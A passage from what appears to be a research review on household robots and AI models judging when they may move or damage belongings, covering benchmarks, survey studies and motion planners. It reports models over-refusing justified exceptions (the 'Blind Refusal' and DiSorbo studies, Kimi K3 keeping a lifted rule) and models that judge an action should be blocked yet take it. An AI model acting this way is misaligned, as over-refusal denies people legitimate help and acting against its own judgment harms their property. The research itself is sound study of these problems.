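Here *F* is the set of features the user would actually allow the robot to change. V(*Q*, *F*) is the value of the best plan the robot can follow after asking about *Q*, and *Q*′ is any other set it could have asked about. The maximum is over every possible *Q*′ and *F*.

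Suppose the robot fetching the glasses may ask one question. Crossing the rug takes 40 seconds, moving the box takes 70, and a route that changes nothing takes 100 (the times are invented). If the robot asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is off limits but the box would have been fine. The trip then takes 100 seconds instead of 70, a regret of 30 seconds. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is off limits but the rug would have been fine. The regret is then 60 seconds, so the robot should ask about the rug.

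In 1,500 simulated trials with carpets in random places, the method always found a question set as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it was faster. Its advantage over a simpler method that picks features greedily was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. No people took part, and the simulated user always gave a definite answer.

People attach conditions to their answers. Zhang and colleagues mention doors that the robot may open if it closes them again, and whether it may leave them open is a separate question. One answer could also cover every box in the home if people treat all boxes alike, but a housemate with one box of old cables and one of letters would not want the robot to assume that it does.

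Sometimes no plan is safe until somebody gives permission, for instance when a box blocks the only way to the shelf. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, the robot handles this case by asking about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

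These methods choose between questions, but they don't weigh the benefit of a question against the annoyance of being asked. A simple rule can do this. Let *p* be the chance that the person would allow the act, G the benefit if the robot does it with permission, L the harm if the robot does it and the person objects, and *c* the annoyance of being interrupted, with G, L and *c* in the same units.

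If the robot leaves the thing alone, it gains nothing and harms nobody. Going ahead without asking is worth *p*G − (1 − *p*)L on average. Asking first is worth *p*G − *c*, because the robot goes ahead only if the answer is yes. So asking is the best choice when

*c* < *p*G and *c* < (1 − *p*)L

The burden of the interruption has to be smaller than both the benefit the robot expects from asking and the harm it expects from not asking. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for pushing the housemate's box aside, loses 40 for upsetting the housemate, and loses 3 for asking a question (these numbers are also invented).

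| Chance that the housemate allows it | *p*G | (1 − *p*)L | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 32 | Leave the box alone |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | Ask |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 | Push the box |

With these numbers, the robot should ask whenever the chance is between 30% and 92.5%. If one answer applies to the next ten trips, both middle columns grow tenfold, and asking becomes the best choice in all three rows. Questions are therefore most valuable in a robot's first weeks in a home, if the answers stay valid. An answer may become outdated, for example when a housemate lets the robot move a box of magazines and later fills the box with glasses.

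Under this rule, a robot using the method of Zhang and colleagues behaves as if L were unlimited, because it never changes anything without permission. Even at 95%, it would ask or leave the box alone. That caution seems right for a housemate's letters but excessive for a doormat.

The hardest number to find is L, because it depends on the housemate, and ratings of damage usually come from the robot's user.

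### Whose answer counts?

Zhang and colleagues refer to "the user", and Kotapati and colleagues call the one resident in each session the preference owner, but most shared homes have no single person who fits these descriptions. In the home with the damaged plant, the mother made the final decisions about cleaning, and when she rejected the robot, the whole household stopped using it. A robot that obeyed only the person in charge of the housework would presumably suit many families but would work badly for four flatmates.

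How a robot should settle a disagreement within a household probably depends on what the disagreement is about. A vote should not decide what happens to one person's belongings, so three flatmates cannot vote to let a robot read the fourth one's letters. A majority vote or a compromise seems reasonable for deciding when to vacuum the shared living room, because that affects everybody and is not any one person's decision.

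For shared things, a robot could also follow whoever is strictest. This protects the person who minds most, but it can make the robot nearly useless. If each of four people has an 80% chance of allowing an act, and their opinions are unrelated, all four would allow it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If people who live together always agreed, the figure would be 80%. How much this rule restricts the robot therefore depends on how much opinions vary within households rather than between them, which can't be determined from existing surveys.

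Asking whoever is nearby is the easiest method to build, but it gives most of the influence to the person who spends the most time at home. If the robot asks everybody together, children may follow their parents, as they seem to have done in Fink's interviews. A safer method would be to ask each person separately and bring only the disagreements to the whole household.

The robot would then need to remember who gave each answer. If one resident moves a glass to the left and another moves it back, a robot that stores only the position will treat the second correction as an update. A robot that also stores who made each correction can tell that the two residents disagree and ask them to settle it.

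## Do models judge situations they have not seen as people do?

However many questions a robot asks in its first weeks, it will keep meeting things nobody has told it about, such as a guest's suitcase standing where the housemate's box used to be. It then depends on generalization, which means judging correctly about situations, people or homes that were not in the training data. A model can generalize well in one way and badly in another, so it helps to keep four tests apart:

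- In a new situation, the people and their rules stay the same but the event is unfamiliar, like the suitcase.
- With a new group of people, a model that learned from Americans in their twenties might have to judge for a retired couple in Seoul.
- With a new household rule, the robot moves into a home where people do something differently, perhaps the opposite of what is usual.
- With one changed detail, everything is as before except a single fact that matters morally. For example, the housemate has now said yes.

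Recent models are good at following stated rules and at predicting what Americans think on average. They are less reliable when a rule has an exception or is unstated. There is very little evidence about how well they would judge situations in a real home they had never seen.

### How to score 70.60 by always saying no

The stories about Hank and his neighbor differ only in the stranger's offer and the damage, so they test changes in individual details. In 2022, Jin and colleagues gave 54 of these stories to language models and counted an answer as correct if it matched what most people had said. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, scored 70.60 out of 100, the same as a program that always answers "no".

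Most people permitted the act in 11 of the 54 stories (20.37%) and rejected it in the other 43 (79.63%). The score is based on F1, which for a given answer is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For the answer "no", *P* is the share of the program's "no" answers that are correct, and *R* is the share of the true "no" cases that it finds. A program that always says "no" has *P* = 43/54 = 0.7963 and *R* = 1, so its F1 for "no" is 2 × 0.7963/1.7963 = 0.8866. Its F1 for "yes" is 0, because it never says yes. The overall score weights the two by how common each answer is:

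0.7963 × 0.8866 + 0.2037 × 0 = 0.7060

So the score is high only because people usually say no. A robot that judged like this would never damage other people's property without permission. It would also tell Hank to let the stranger kill his son rather than paint over a mural, although most people thought painting over it was acceptable.

Delphi scored 33.33 on the stories about jumping a queue, where people permitted half the acts. This is again the score for always saying no. A later version, trained on 200,000 more situations, still scored 70.60 on the property stories. Two other models scored 6.89 on the property stories, the same as a program that always says yes.

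Scores like these can still easily mislead. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a set of questions about virtues in which the same answer is correct 88.3% of the time. GPT-5 and two open models all scored lower than that, so each would have done better by giving that answer every time.

### Asking the model what a rule is for

Jin and colleagues also tried to make a model reason more like people. Before asking InstructGPT for a verdict, they asked it what the rule was for and who would lose or gain if someone broke it. The model's overall score rose from 53.94 to 64.47.

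Nearly all the gain came from the queue stories, where the score rose from 42.40 to 62.10. On the property stories it rose from 70.00 to 70.68, a difference far smaller than the variation between prompt wordings. The older GPT-3 scored 72.58 on those stories without any extra questions.

It is also doubtful that the model understood what the rules were for. When Jin and colleagues checked its answers to the individual questions, it scored below random guessing on the question about a rule's purpose (36.56 against 41.50). The questions may have helped mainly by making the model more likely to say yes. In 98.5% of its mistakes without the questions, the model forbade an act that people permitted. With the questions, the figure was 67%. Saying yes more often helps when people permit half the acts, but not much when they permit a fifth.

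InstructGPT's explanations also left out 38.5% of the people who would be affected. In a shared home, a robot that left out a housemate would be more likely to judge moving the box acceptable.

The model was also poor at estimating owners' prices. Jin and colleagues compared its estimates with people's answers on a logarithmic scale, and the average error was 1.77 for damage to the neighbor's property, compared with 0.711 for a broader set of actions. If the logarithms are base 10, its property estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 59, and the others by a factor of about 5. If they are natural logarithms, the factors are about 6 and 2. A robot that weighs a leak against a cable tie needs more accurate estimates than these, although no single estimate could have matched everyone's answers.

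### Do newer models make exceptions?

No one seems to have published scores for newer models on the same 54 stories. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with 130 new stories about Hank. He gets over $1 million for trivial damage in the hard stories, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the neighbor's lawn, and less than $20 for serious damage in the easy ones, such as breaking all the windows.

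The researchers used these stories to develop four prompts. They then tried the prompts with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 240 stories about AI agents. In one story, an agent considers opening a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator who can't be reached. Half of the stories were easy and half were hard, so a model that always said no would score only 50%.

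All four models were nearly perfect on the easy stories. On the hard ones, they did badly when the prompt told them to find a rule and apply it and were almost always right when it told them to imagine a negotiation between everyone affected. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, they did reasonably well, but clearly worse than on the easy stories.

This is a big improvement on InstructGPT, but it doesn't show that the models judge as people do. The researchers set the correct answers by working out what would benefit everyone, not by polling the public, so "yes" was correct in every hard story. Many people in the original experiment said no even to the largest sums for the mildest damage, so they would fail this test. The negotiation prompt also told the models to treat the outcome of the negotiation as the moral answer, the same standard the researchers had used, so the high scores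 show that the models can follow the procedure when told to. The new Hank stories also leave out everything between $20 and $1 million, which includes most of the damage that could happen in a kitchen.

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared models with people. They gave 303 people six scenarios in which somebody has set a limit, and varied in small steps how far the case went beyond it. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. In this case, 92.3% of participants would buy it.

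People became stricter the further a request exceeded a limit. For example, 40.4% refused to approve a delivery to an address 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, and 90.6% refused when the address was 15 miles outside. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, mostly refused whatever the distance. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and excess. The Gemini models were the most flexible, but people still refused significantly less often than they did in 48 of the combinations.

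Telling the models to reason by a particular ethical theory barely helped. GPT-4o generated the argument that paying the extra cent would be a minor breach of integrity. Further training on 50 people's decisions and their reasons made the models' judgments more like people's, even in scenarios unrelated to the one used for training. Training on the decisions alone helped less. This is some of the best evidence that a model can apply human judgment to a new situation. It is also a good reason to have people explain their answers in surveys about robot damage.

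Models were still somewhat rigid about rules in 2026. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule might not hold, so they often seem to have recognized that reason and refused anyway. The researchers themselves decided which rules were indefensible rather than surveying people.

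Rigid models may still understand what a rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a vignette in which an apartment owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and somebody walks in wearing brand-new ones. This breaks the wording of the rule but does no harm to the floor. Earlier studies with similar vignettes found that models' answers correlated very highly with people's but varied less. However, the question in those vignettes is whether somebody has broken a rule. A model could answer that question roughly as people do and still refuse to break a rule itself.

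Models are very strict about a friend's price limit, but the vision-language models in RobotValues gave very little weight to privacy. One likely reason for the difference is that the friend's limit is written in the prompt, while nobody in a RobotValues scene has told the robot to respect anyone's privacy. Models can neglect unstated rules even if they apply stated ones too strictly.

### Predicting what Americans think on average

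Models do well, however, at predicting how a large group will rate ordinary behavior. Strimling and colleagues asked four models to predict the average American rating of 555 pairings of a behavior and a place. They then measured how far each model and each of the 555 survey participants was from the averages.

| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Average error on the 0–9 scale | Participants it beat | Participants it beat using whole numbers |
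|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because participants could answer only in whole numbers.

These predictions are impressive because, as far as is known, nobody trained the models on this survey's answers. But the situations were hardly new, since people have written a great deal about churches, buses and job interviews. The survey also extends a 1974 study whose results may have been described in the models' training data.

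The models also shared some mistakes. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.00 on average, while the models predicted between 1.04 and 1.92. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models' predictions reflected mumbling's bad reputation and failed to account for it being the least disturbing way to talk during a film. Three of the four models rated reading in church far too low, perhaps because they based the rating on reading a novel rather than a hymn book. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did.

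Across all scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A robot maker who used one model to check another would therefore catch fewer mistakes than expected, because the two would often err in the same direction. This is also a concern for datasets in which one language model writes the scenes and another approves them.

### Why the average is not enough

The comparison with individuals favors the models, because the models predicted the average rating while participants gave their own. For a typical scenario, the standard deviation of people's ratings was about 2 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 points. A participant who knew the average rating exactly, but disagreed with it by a typical amount, would therefore have an "error" of about 1.6, twice that of GPT-5.

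Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are partly reporting what society expects, so the two tasks overlap. They also suggest giving people and models the same task in future studies. People might do considerably better if they were trying to guess the average.

Even a perfect prediction of the average may not help a robot much in a particular home. Suppose 85% of people don't mind a robot moving their shoes off the mat, and 15% mind a great deal. Those percentages don't show which group the people in a given home belong to. A robot that always follows the majority view will annoy the 15% every time it moves their shoes.

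Each of the 555 scenarios names a behavior and a place, but none gives an unusual reason for the behavior, so a model could predict them all well and still misjudge an emergency, such as the one behind the locked bathroom door. If 2% of the situations in a test are exceptions like this, a model that always follows the usual rule scores 98% and gets every exception wrong.

### Whose opinions do the models match?

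Models' answers are closer to those of some groups of people than others. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with 100 Americans on 400 rules of thumb from sources such as advice columns and online confessions. The models and the people estimated how many people would agree with each rule, choosing one of five answers from "less than 1%" to "more than 90%". Fifty of the Americans answered for each rule.

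Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two were closest to people aged 30 to 39. Eight were closest to people who earned $75,000 to $100,000 a year. The other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to people who earned under $30,000, so the income pattern is weaker than the age pattern.

All 11 models' judgments were closest to those of people who had never married and people without children. This is a concern for household robots because people who live with a partner or children have had to work out rules for a shared home. The models might well misjudge what parents would let a robot do around a sleeping baby.

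This study provides limited evidence. It had a hundred participants, so dividing them by age, income and family leaves small groups. The study also used each group's most common answer, which hides minority views within the group. In a small group, that answer depends more on chance, which can make the group look further from every model than it is. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

The models also agreed with one another more than people did, though neither group agreed much. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.16, depending on the prompt, and the people scored −0.03. So asking several models won't show the range of opinion that asking several people would.

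A full test of how models generalize to new groups would require training a model on the answers of some groups and testing it on a group it had never seen. None of this work does that. Telling a model whom to imagine, as Abels and colleagues did, is only a partial substitute.

### Which mug does the speaker mean?

When somebody says "Hand me the mug" with several mugs on the counter, the right choice can depend on an unstated norm. Someone about to serve coffee wants a clean mug, while someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) used requests like this in *Where Norms and References Collide* to test whether models know such norms. These requests are a good way to test the effect of changing one detail, because the same words can refer to a different object when the task changes.

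The researchers wrote 120 questions and put them to 210 people. They kept the 51 questions in which their intended object got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then swapped objects and settings in these to produce 9,000 questions, which no one else checked.

Given only a description of the scene, GPT-4.1 chose the intended object 57% of the time. A formal description, which listed every object and its properties in logical notation, raised this only to 60%. Listing the norms as well raised it to 99.6%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini went from 43% to 94%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a firm grasp of the norms but can follow them when they are listed.

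People didn't always choose the intended object either. They could select more than one object, and on the 51 questions they picked only the intended one in about half of their responses and picked it along with something else in roughly another third. GPT-4.1's 57% may therefore be no worse than an ordinary person's score. Its 99.6% shows that it can follow the researchers' list of norms, but doesn't show that it agrees with people. Most of the models were also small or already old by 2026.

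The nine question categories cover clean and dirty things, decorations, objects in use, and hazards. None covers ownership, although the paper gives "Do not touch something that does not belong to you" as an example of the kind of norm it studies.

### A week with Margaret and Arthur

In *LUDIUS*, a test from November 2026, much newer vision-language models control a simulated household robot over six simulated weeks and 750 scored episodes. Three of the weeks involve an older couple called Margaret and Arthur, an engaged couple, and two roommates. The other three focus on safety, household rules, and requests that affect several people.

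The model is given a panoramic picture from the robot's position and what people say. It acts by choosing commands such as "move to", "pick up" and "say". Another language model plays the residents, who react to the robot's actions. Where possible, a program checks facts, such as who is holding an object at the end, to decide whether the robot passed. A language model judges the conversations, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 46 of the 50 items checked.

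Several episodes resemble the problem of the housemate's box. In one, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is because she is still using it, and Arthur then asks for it. To pass, the robot must leave the notebook in place, explain the conflict, and offer Arthur another way to get what he needs. In another, Arthur goes off to wash with the blue towel, which Margaret keeps for guests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 told him the towel was for guests, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered, "All right, Arthur."

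The table shows the percentage of episodes that each model passed.

| Model | All six weeks | Week of household rules | Week of requests affecting several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 85 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 87 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 82 | 71 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 87 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 77 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9 | 78 | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3 | 72 | 56 |
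| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.5 | 62 | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after extra training | 52.9 | 54 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 49 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 35.1 | 27 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 33.7 | 48 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.8 | 35 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 37 | 13 |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, passed fewer than a third as many episodes as GPT-6 Astra, so results from models of that age, or from Delphi, are a poor guide to what a robot could do in late 2026.

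All the leading models did worst in the week of requests that affect several people. On average, the best models from six developers passed 87.4% of the episodes that tested memory of facts about residents, but only 66.1% of those that tested whether they could work out what each resident knew or believed. In about half of the leading models' failures on knowledge and beliefs, somebody had moved an object, another resident still believed it was in its old place, and the robot didn't correct them in time. A robot that moves a housemate's box also has to remember that the housemate doesn't know it has been moved.

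These scores don't measure agreement with the public. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the episodes and scoring criteria, and human reviewers corrected them. Each episode has one correct outcome, though real households would sometimes disagree with it.

### Turning the rules around

The week of household rules follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot receives the rules in advance, including one to serve elders before children. A model might pass because it read this rule or because it had already learned the custom. The researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes to tell these explanations apart, for instance by requiring the robot to serve children first.

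Across seven models, 57 pairings of a model and an episode passed under the original rules, and 56 of those also passed under the reversed rules. The one failure was Gemini 4 Argon, which searched its memory until it ran out of permitted steps, so the failure doesn't suggest that it preferred the old rule.

This is strong evidence that leading models will follow an unfamiliar household rule if somebody tells them about it. If a family says that the robot may open closed doors but must never touch the doormat, a good model will probably comply. But the researchers left out episodes that a model had failed under the original rules, so 56 out of 57 is not a general success rate. It also can't show whether a robot would notice a rule the family never stated.

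Models had more trouble when a rule stopped applying. In one episode, Emma wanted something filling before an exam. The family had set food aside for a ceremony, but Grandma had since said everyone could share it. Kimi K3 still told Emma some of the dishes were off-limits. A robot could likewise treat a housemate's box as off-limits after the housemate has said it can be thrown out.

The rules come from one family's Seollal customs, and the researchers acknowledge that changing them "does not establish generalization across households, communities, or cultures."

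### Does practice in one home help in another?

The same researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, extra training, and the share of episodes it passed rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. The training data contained none of the test's episodes, houses or residents, but about a quarter of it (122,358 of 503,712 examples) came from the same simulator. Those examples covered the same social skills, and the researchers selected them partly with the test's own scoring program. The researchers say the gain is not evidence of better social reasoning outside the test. Han and colleagues' training on RobotValues has a similar weakness, because one generator produced both the training and test scenes.

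Much of the gain also had little to do with judgment. The original model often wrote a sensible reply without using the "say" command, so nobody in the simulation heard it. A separate score measures whether the robot was at least trying to do the right thing. Its average across all episodes rose from about 57% to 66%, much less than the pass rate did. In the safety week it fell from 60% to 55%, even though the model passed more of those episodes.

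A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether lessons from one home apply in others. The researchers left the model unchanged and used a program to improve its written instructions by trial and error. When the program practiced on 150 episodes from the engaged couple's home, the pass rate in the other five weeks rose only from 25.7% to 29.8%, which could be chance. In the week of requests affecting several people, the rate fell from 20% to 11%. When the program practiced on 79 scenes from five different houses, the pass rate in the same five weeks rose to 40.2%.

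So a smaller number of scenes from more homes helped more than a larger number from fewer homes. The scenes may have differed in other ways, and the same procedure did not help the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at all. Still, a company with a limited budget for collecting household norms would probably do better to visit many homes briefly than to study one for months.

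## Does a sound judgment about damage carry over into how the robot moves?

A robot can correctly identify that the vase must not fall and still knock it over with its elbow. If a VLM outputs only the next step, and the software that moves the arm accounts for only the glasses and the time, the VLM's judgment about the vase has no effect on the movement. Even *LUDIUS*, which scores trying and succeeding separately, doesn't require models to plan the arm's path.

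Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. This removes the need for a separate program to translate the judgment into movement, but the VLA can still produce movements that conflict with it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs scenes that require the same movement, which is harmless in one scene and harmful in the other, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The researchers trained four VLAs on harmless tasks only. As the models got better at these, they also carried out more of the harmful ones, and the researchers saw the same problem on a real robot arm.

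Language models that operate software show a similar gap between judgment and action. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), models judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. The information behind that judgment was still detectable inside the model when it chose an action. Interventions that strongly changed the judgment had much less effect on the choice. If robots work the same way, training a model to give better answers about damage to vases may do little to stop the robot from breaking them.

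### From a judgment to a path

One remedy is to make the judgment part of the route calculation. Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, do this for a robot arm that has to reach an object on a crowded table, where avoiding all contact may be impossible. Their system works in five steps:

1. A camera photographs the table, and a program outlines and numbers the objects.
2. GPT-4o gives each object a whole number from 0 to 10. A higher number means that the object tolerates contact less well. In one scene, a toy bear got 3 and a wine glass got 8. The target gets −1.
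3. The system enters these costs in a three-dimensional grid, then flattens it into a map seen from above, keeping the highest cost at each spot.
4. The arm may push objects that cost 5 or less, but the planner rejects any position where the gripper overlaps one that costs 6 or more. For points along the edge of each pushable object, the system simulates slightly different pushes and checks what the object would run into.
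5. A search algorithm called A* finds the cheapest sequence of moves, turns and pushes, keeping track of where the pushed objects end up.

The fourth step makes the costs depend on direction. A simulated push gets a safety score *u* of 1 if the object hits nothing, 0.6 if it hits something pushable, 0.1 if it hits something costly, and 0.025 if it hits the target. (Bumping the target therefore counts as worse than bumping a wine glass, presumably because it makes the task harder.) The safety of pushing at a given point is the weighted average

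*f* = Σ *l*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / Σ *l*ᵢ

where the weight *l* is larger for pushes that go straight into the object. The cost on the final map is

M′ = αM + (1 − α)(10 − 10*f*)

where M is GPT-4o's cost for the object and α sets how much that cost counts compared with the direction of the push. The planner then charges 8 + 10M′ for the push.

### A pillow, a box and a vase

Suppose the glasses are behind a pillow, a box and a vase, to which GPT-4o has given costs of 1, 4 and 9, and α is 0.5 (these numbers are invented). At each point, the system simulates three pushes of equal length, one straight and one angled 25 degrees to each side. With IMPACT's settings, the straight push has a relative weight of 1 and each angled push has a relative weight of 0.37.

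If the arm pushes the pillow to the right, the straight push and one of the angled pushes drive it into the vase. So *f* is (1 × 0.1 + 0.37 × 0.1 + 0.37 × 1)/1.74, or 0.29. The other pushes in this table hit nothing.

| Push | M | *f* | M′ | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, away from the vase | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Box, into open space | 4 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| Pillow, towards the vase | 1 | 0.29 | 4.0 | 48 |

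The best option is to push the pillow away from the vase. If the gripper doesn't fit between them, the robot pushes the box, even though the pillow is softer. A planner that used only GPT-4o's costs, 18 for the pillow and 48 for the box, would push the pillow into the vase.

A one-point difference in GPT-4o's rating can decide whether the robot pushes the housemate's box. Suppose the robot could also take a detour that touches nothing and has a cost of 40. It would still push the box, at a cost of 28, and would do so even if GPT-4o had rated the box 5, which would raise the cost to 33. But if GPT-4o had rated it 6, the box would be off limits and the robot would take the detour.

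### How well did it work?

Ling and colleagues ran 3,200 simulated trials in 20 scenes. Beforehand, a person marked the one or two objects in each scene that would be worst to hit. A trial counted as a success if the arm reached the target, touched obstacles for less than 100 seconds in total, and moved no marked object 10 cm or more. The penalties GPT-4o assigned to everything the arm hit also had to total less than 10, so the test partly relied on the same guesses that guided the planner.

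| Method | Reached the target | Success | Average movement of marked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 78.0% | 73.8% | 2.5 cm |
| GPT-4o's costs with A*, ignoring push direction | 58.3% | 57.5% | 3.8 cm |
| A*, planning to avoid all contact | 23.3% | 15.8% | 1.9 cm |
| RRT, planning to avoid all contact | 66.8% | 28.8% | 6.5 cm |
| LAPP | 50.0% | 25.0% | 9.2 cm |

RRT builds paths from random samples. Its paths were planned to avoid all contact, but the robot still moved the marked objects by 6.5 cm on average, partly because the arm could not always follow the planned path. In LAPP, an earlier system, a person says what the robot may hit, for example "can collide with toys".

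Setting every object's cost to 0 lowered IMPACT's success rate from 73.8% to 65.0%, while ignoring push direction instead lowered it to 57.5%. So knowing which objects are fragile helped, but working out where a pushed object would go seems to have helped more.

In 200 trials on a real arm across ten scenes, IMPACT succeeded 61% of the time. LAPP succeeded 49% of the time with objects from its training and 40% with new ones. IMPACT's arm sometimes got stuck on a toy bear or hit a bottle while turning its gripper. IMPACT also follows its plan without sensing the scene again, so it can't react if a pillow slides the wrong way.

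### Whose norm is on the map?

GPT-4o guessed the numbers on IMPACT's map, and the researchers set the cut-off between 5 and 6. No owner said what the arm may push. Ling and colleagues list cases among the failures where GPT-4o's numbers did not match people's preferences.

Twenty-five participants watched pairs of videos of the resulting movements, without knowing which method had produced which, and picked the movement they found more acceptable. They generally preferred the methods that used GPT-4o's costs, though not always by much. With RRT as the planner, more people preferred the version with costs in 11 of 20 cases and the collision-free version in six, and there was no overall preference in three.

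This gives the guesses some indirect support. People may prefer the better of two movements and still object to both. They may also have liked a video because the arm reached the target. And the videos couldn't show how people would feel about a housemate's box, because an object's cost depends on what GPT-4o can tell from a picture and a list of the objects, and a favourite mug looks like any other.

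Updating a robot's guesses about what it may touch as it goes doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the owner's wishes. In *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a driving robot sorts obstacles into ones it may touch and ones it may not. If a push fails, the robot reclassifies the obstacle as untouchable. A housemate's box that slides easily would stay classified as touchable, even if the housemate minded.

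### What a success rate leaves out

The standard test of task completion checks only whether the goal is met at the end, such as whether the apple is on the plate. A robot that knocks a bottle off the table on the way therefore still gets a full score.

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, give the example of a robot that has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. The robot drops the mixer on the way and leaves the cabinet open. It scores three of four points on a standard household test because all three appliances are inside. Rasouli and colleagues take away the point for the mixer, leaving two.

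*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) counts both total successes and successes without unsafe contact. Contact is unsafe if the robot moves a non-target object more than 1 cm, turns it more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The paper tests three VLAs on 80 simulated tasks set in an office, a study and two kitchens. Each model made 20 attempts per task in clean scenes and 20 in scenes with 6 to 15 extra objects.

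| Model | Scene | All successes | Successes without unsafe contact | Attempts with unsafe contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Clean | 50% | 47% | 9% |
| | Cluttered | 40% | 28% | 39% |
| π0 | Clean | 60% | 56% | 15% |
| | Cluttered | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| π0.5 | Clean | 70% | 66% | 12% |
| | Cluttered | 61% | 48% | 32% |

In clean scenes, 6% or 7% of each model's successes involved unsafe contact. With clutter, the share rose to 21% for π0.5 and 30% for the other two models. Results were worst in the larger kitchen with clutter, where X-VLA succeeded 65% of the time but only 33% without unsafe contact, so about half of its successes involved unsafe contact.

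A robot can also do damage while failing, so counting only the successes without unsafe contact is incomplete too. Of every 100 attempts that π0.5 made in clutter, 48 succeeded without unsafe contact, 13 succeeded with it, 19 failed with it, and 20 failed without it. All 32 attempts with unsafe contact matter to the household, including the 19 in which the robot failed the task.

These rates don't predict how often a robot would disturb things in a real home, because the researchers deliberately put the extra objects in the arm's way. But six extra objects were enough to roughly triple the rate of unsafe contact, and adding more raised it only slightly.

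In this test, the most capable model in clutter also had the lowest rate of unsafe contact there, but that may not hold generally. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on simulated kitchen tasks and found that 38% to 56% of their successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. Among five models tested under the same conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe attempts stayed close to 50%. The model that succeeded most often ranked sixth of nine for safety.

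The same gap appears when the rule is social and nothing can break. In *NormGym* (2026), Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks, but it both completed the task and followed an unstated norm only 55.3% of the time. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its rate of doing both from 44.0% to 90.7%.

### Where is the line between contact and damage?

Suppose the robot slides the housemate's box 3 cm. This counts as unsafe contact in RoboPRO, which has a 1 cm limit, and in SafeVLA-Bench, which has a 5 mm limit. Rasouli and colleagues would allow it because their limit is 10 cm. IMPACT also uses a 10 cm limit, but only for the marked objects.

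The strictest limit is a twentieth of the loosest. Fan and colleagues chose these limits themselves or based them on technical references, and did not survey householders. They acknowledge that violation rates depend on the limits, although moderate changes left their rankings of models largely the same. A limit in centimetres is also the same for a doormat as for a half-finished jigsaw puzzle.

Measuring damage directly avoids part of this problem. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when force, heat or liquid exceeds what the object can take. A VLA called GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4% of attempts.

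The researchers then removed damaging demonstrations from the training data and tested the result on a real robot arm that shelved cereal and poured water. Unsafe behaviour, such as spilling water on a laptop, fell from 75% of trials to 15%, and task completion rose from 70% to 75%. So a robot can learn to avoid damaging things if its training takes damage into account. However, someone has to enter how much each object can withstand, and these settings don't include how much the owner would mind the damage.

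### When a survey sets the limits

The fullest example of a survey whose results feed into a robot's controller concerns human bodies rather than belongings. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that help with tasks such as washing someone in bed, where the arm often has to touch several parts of the body at once.

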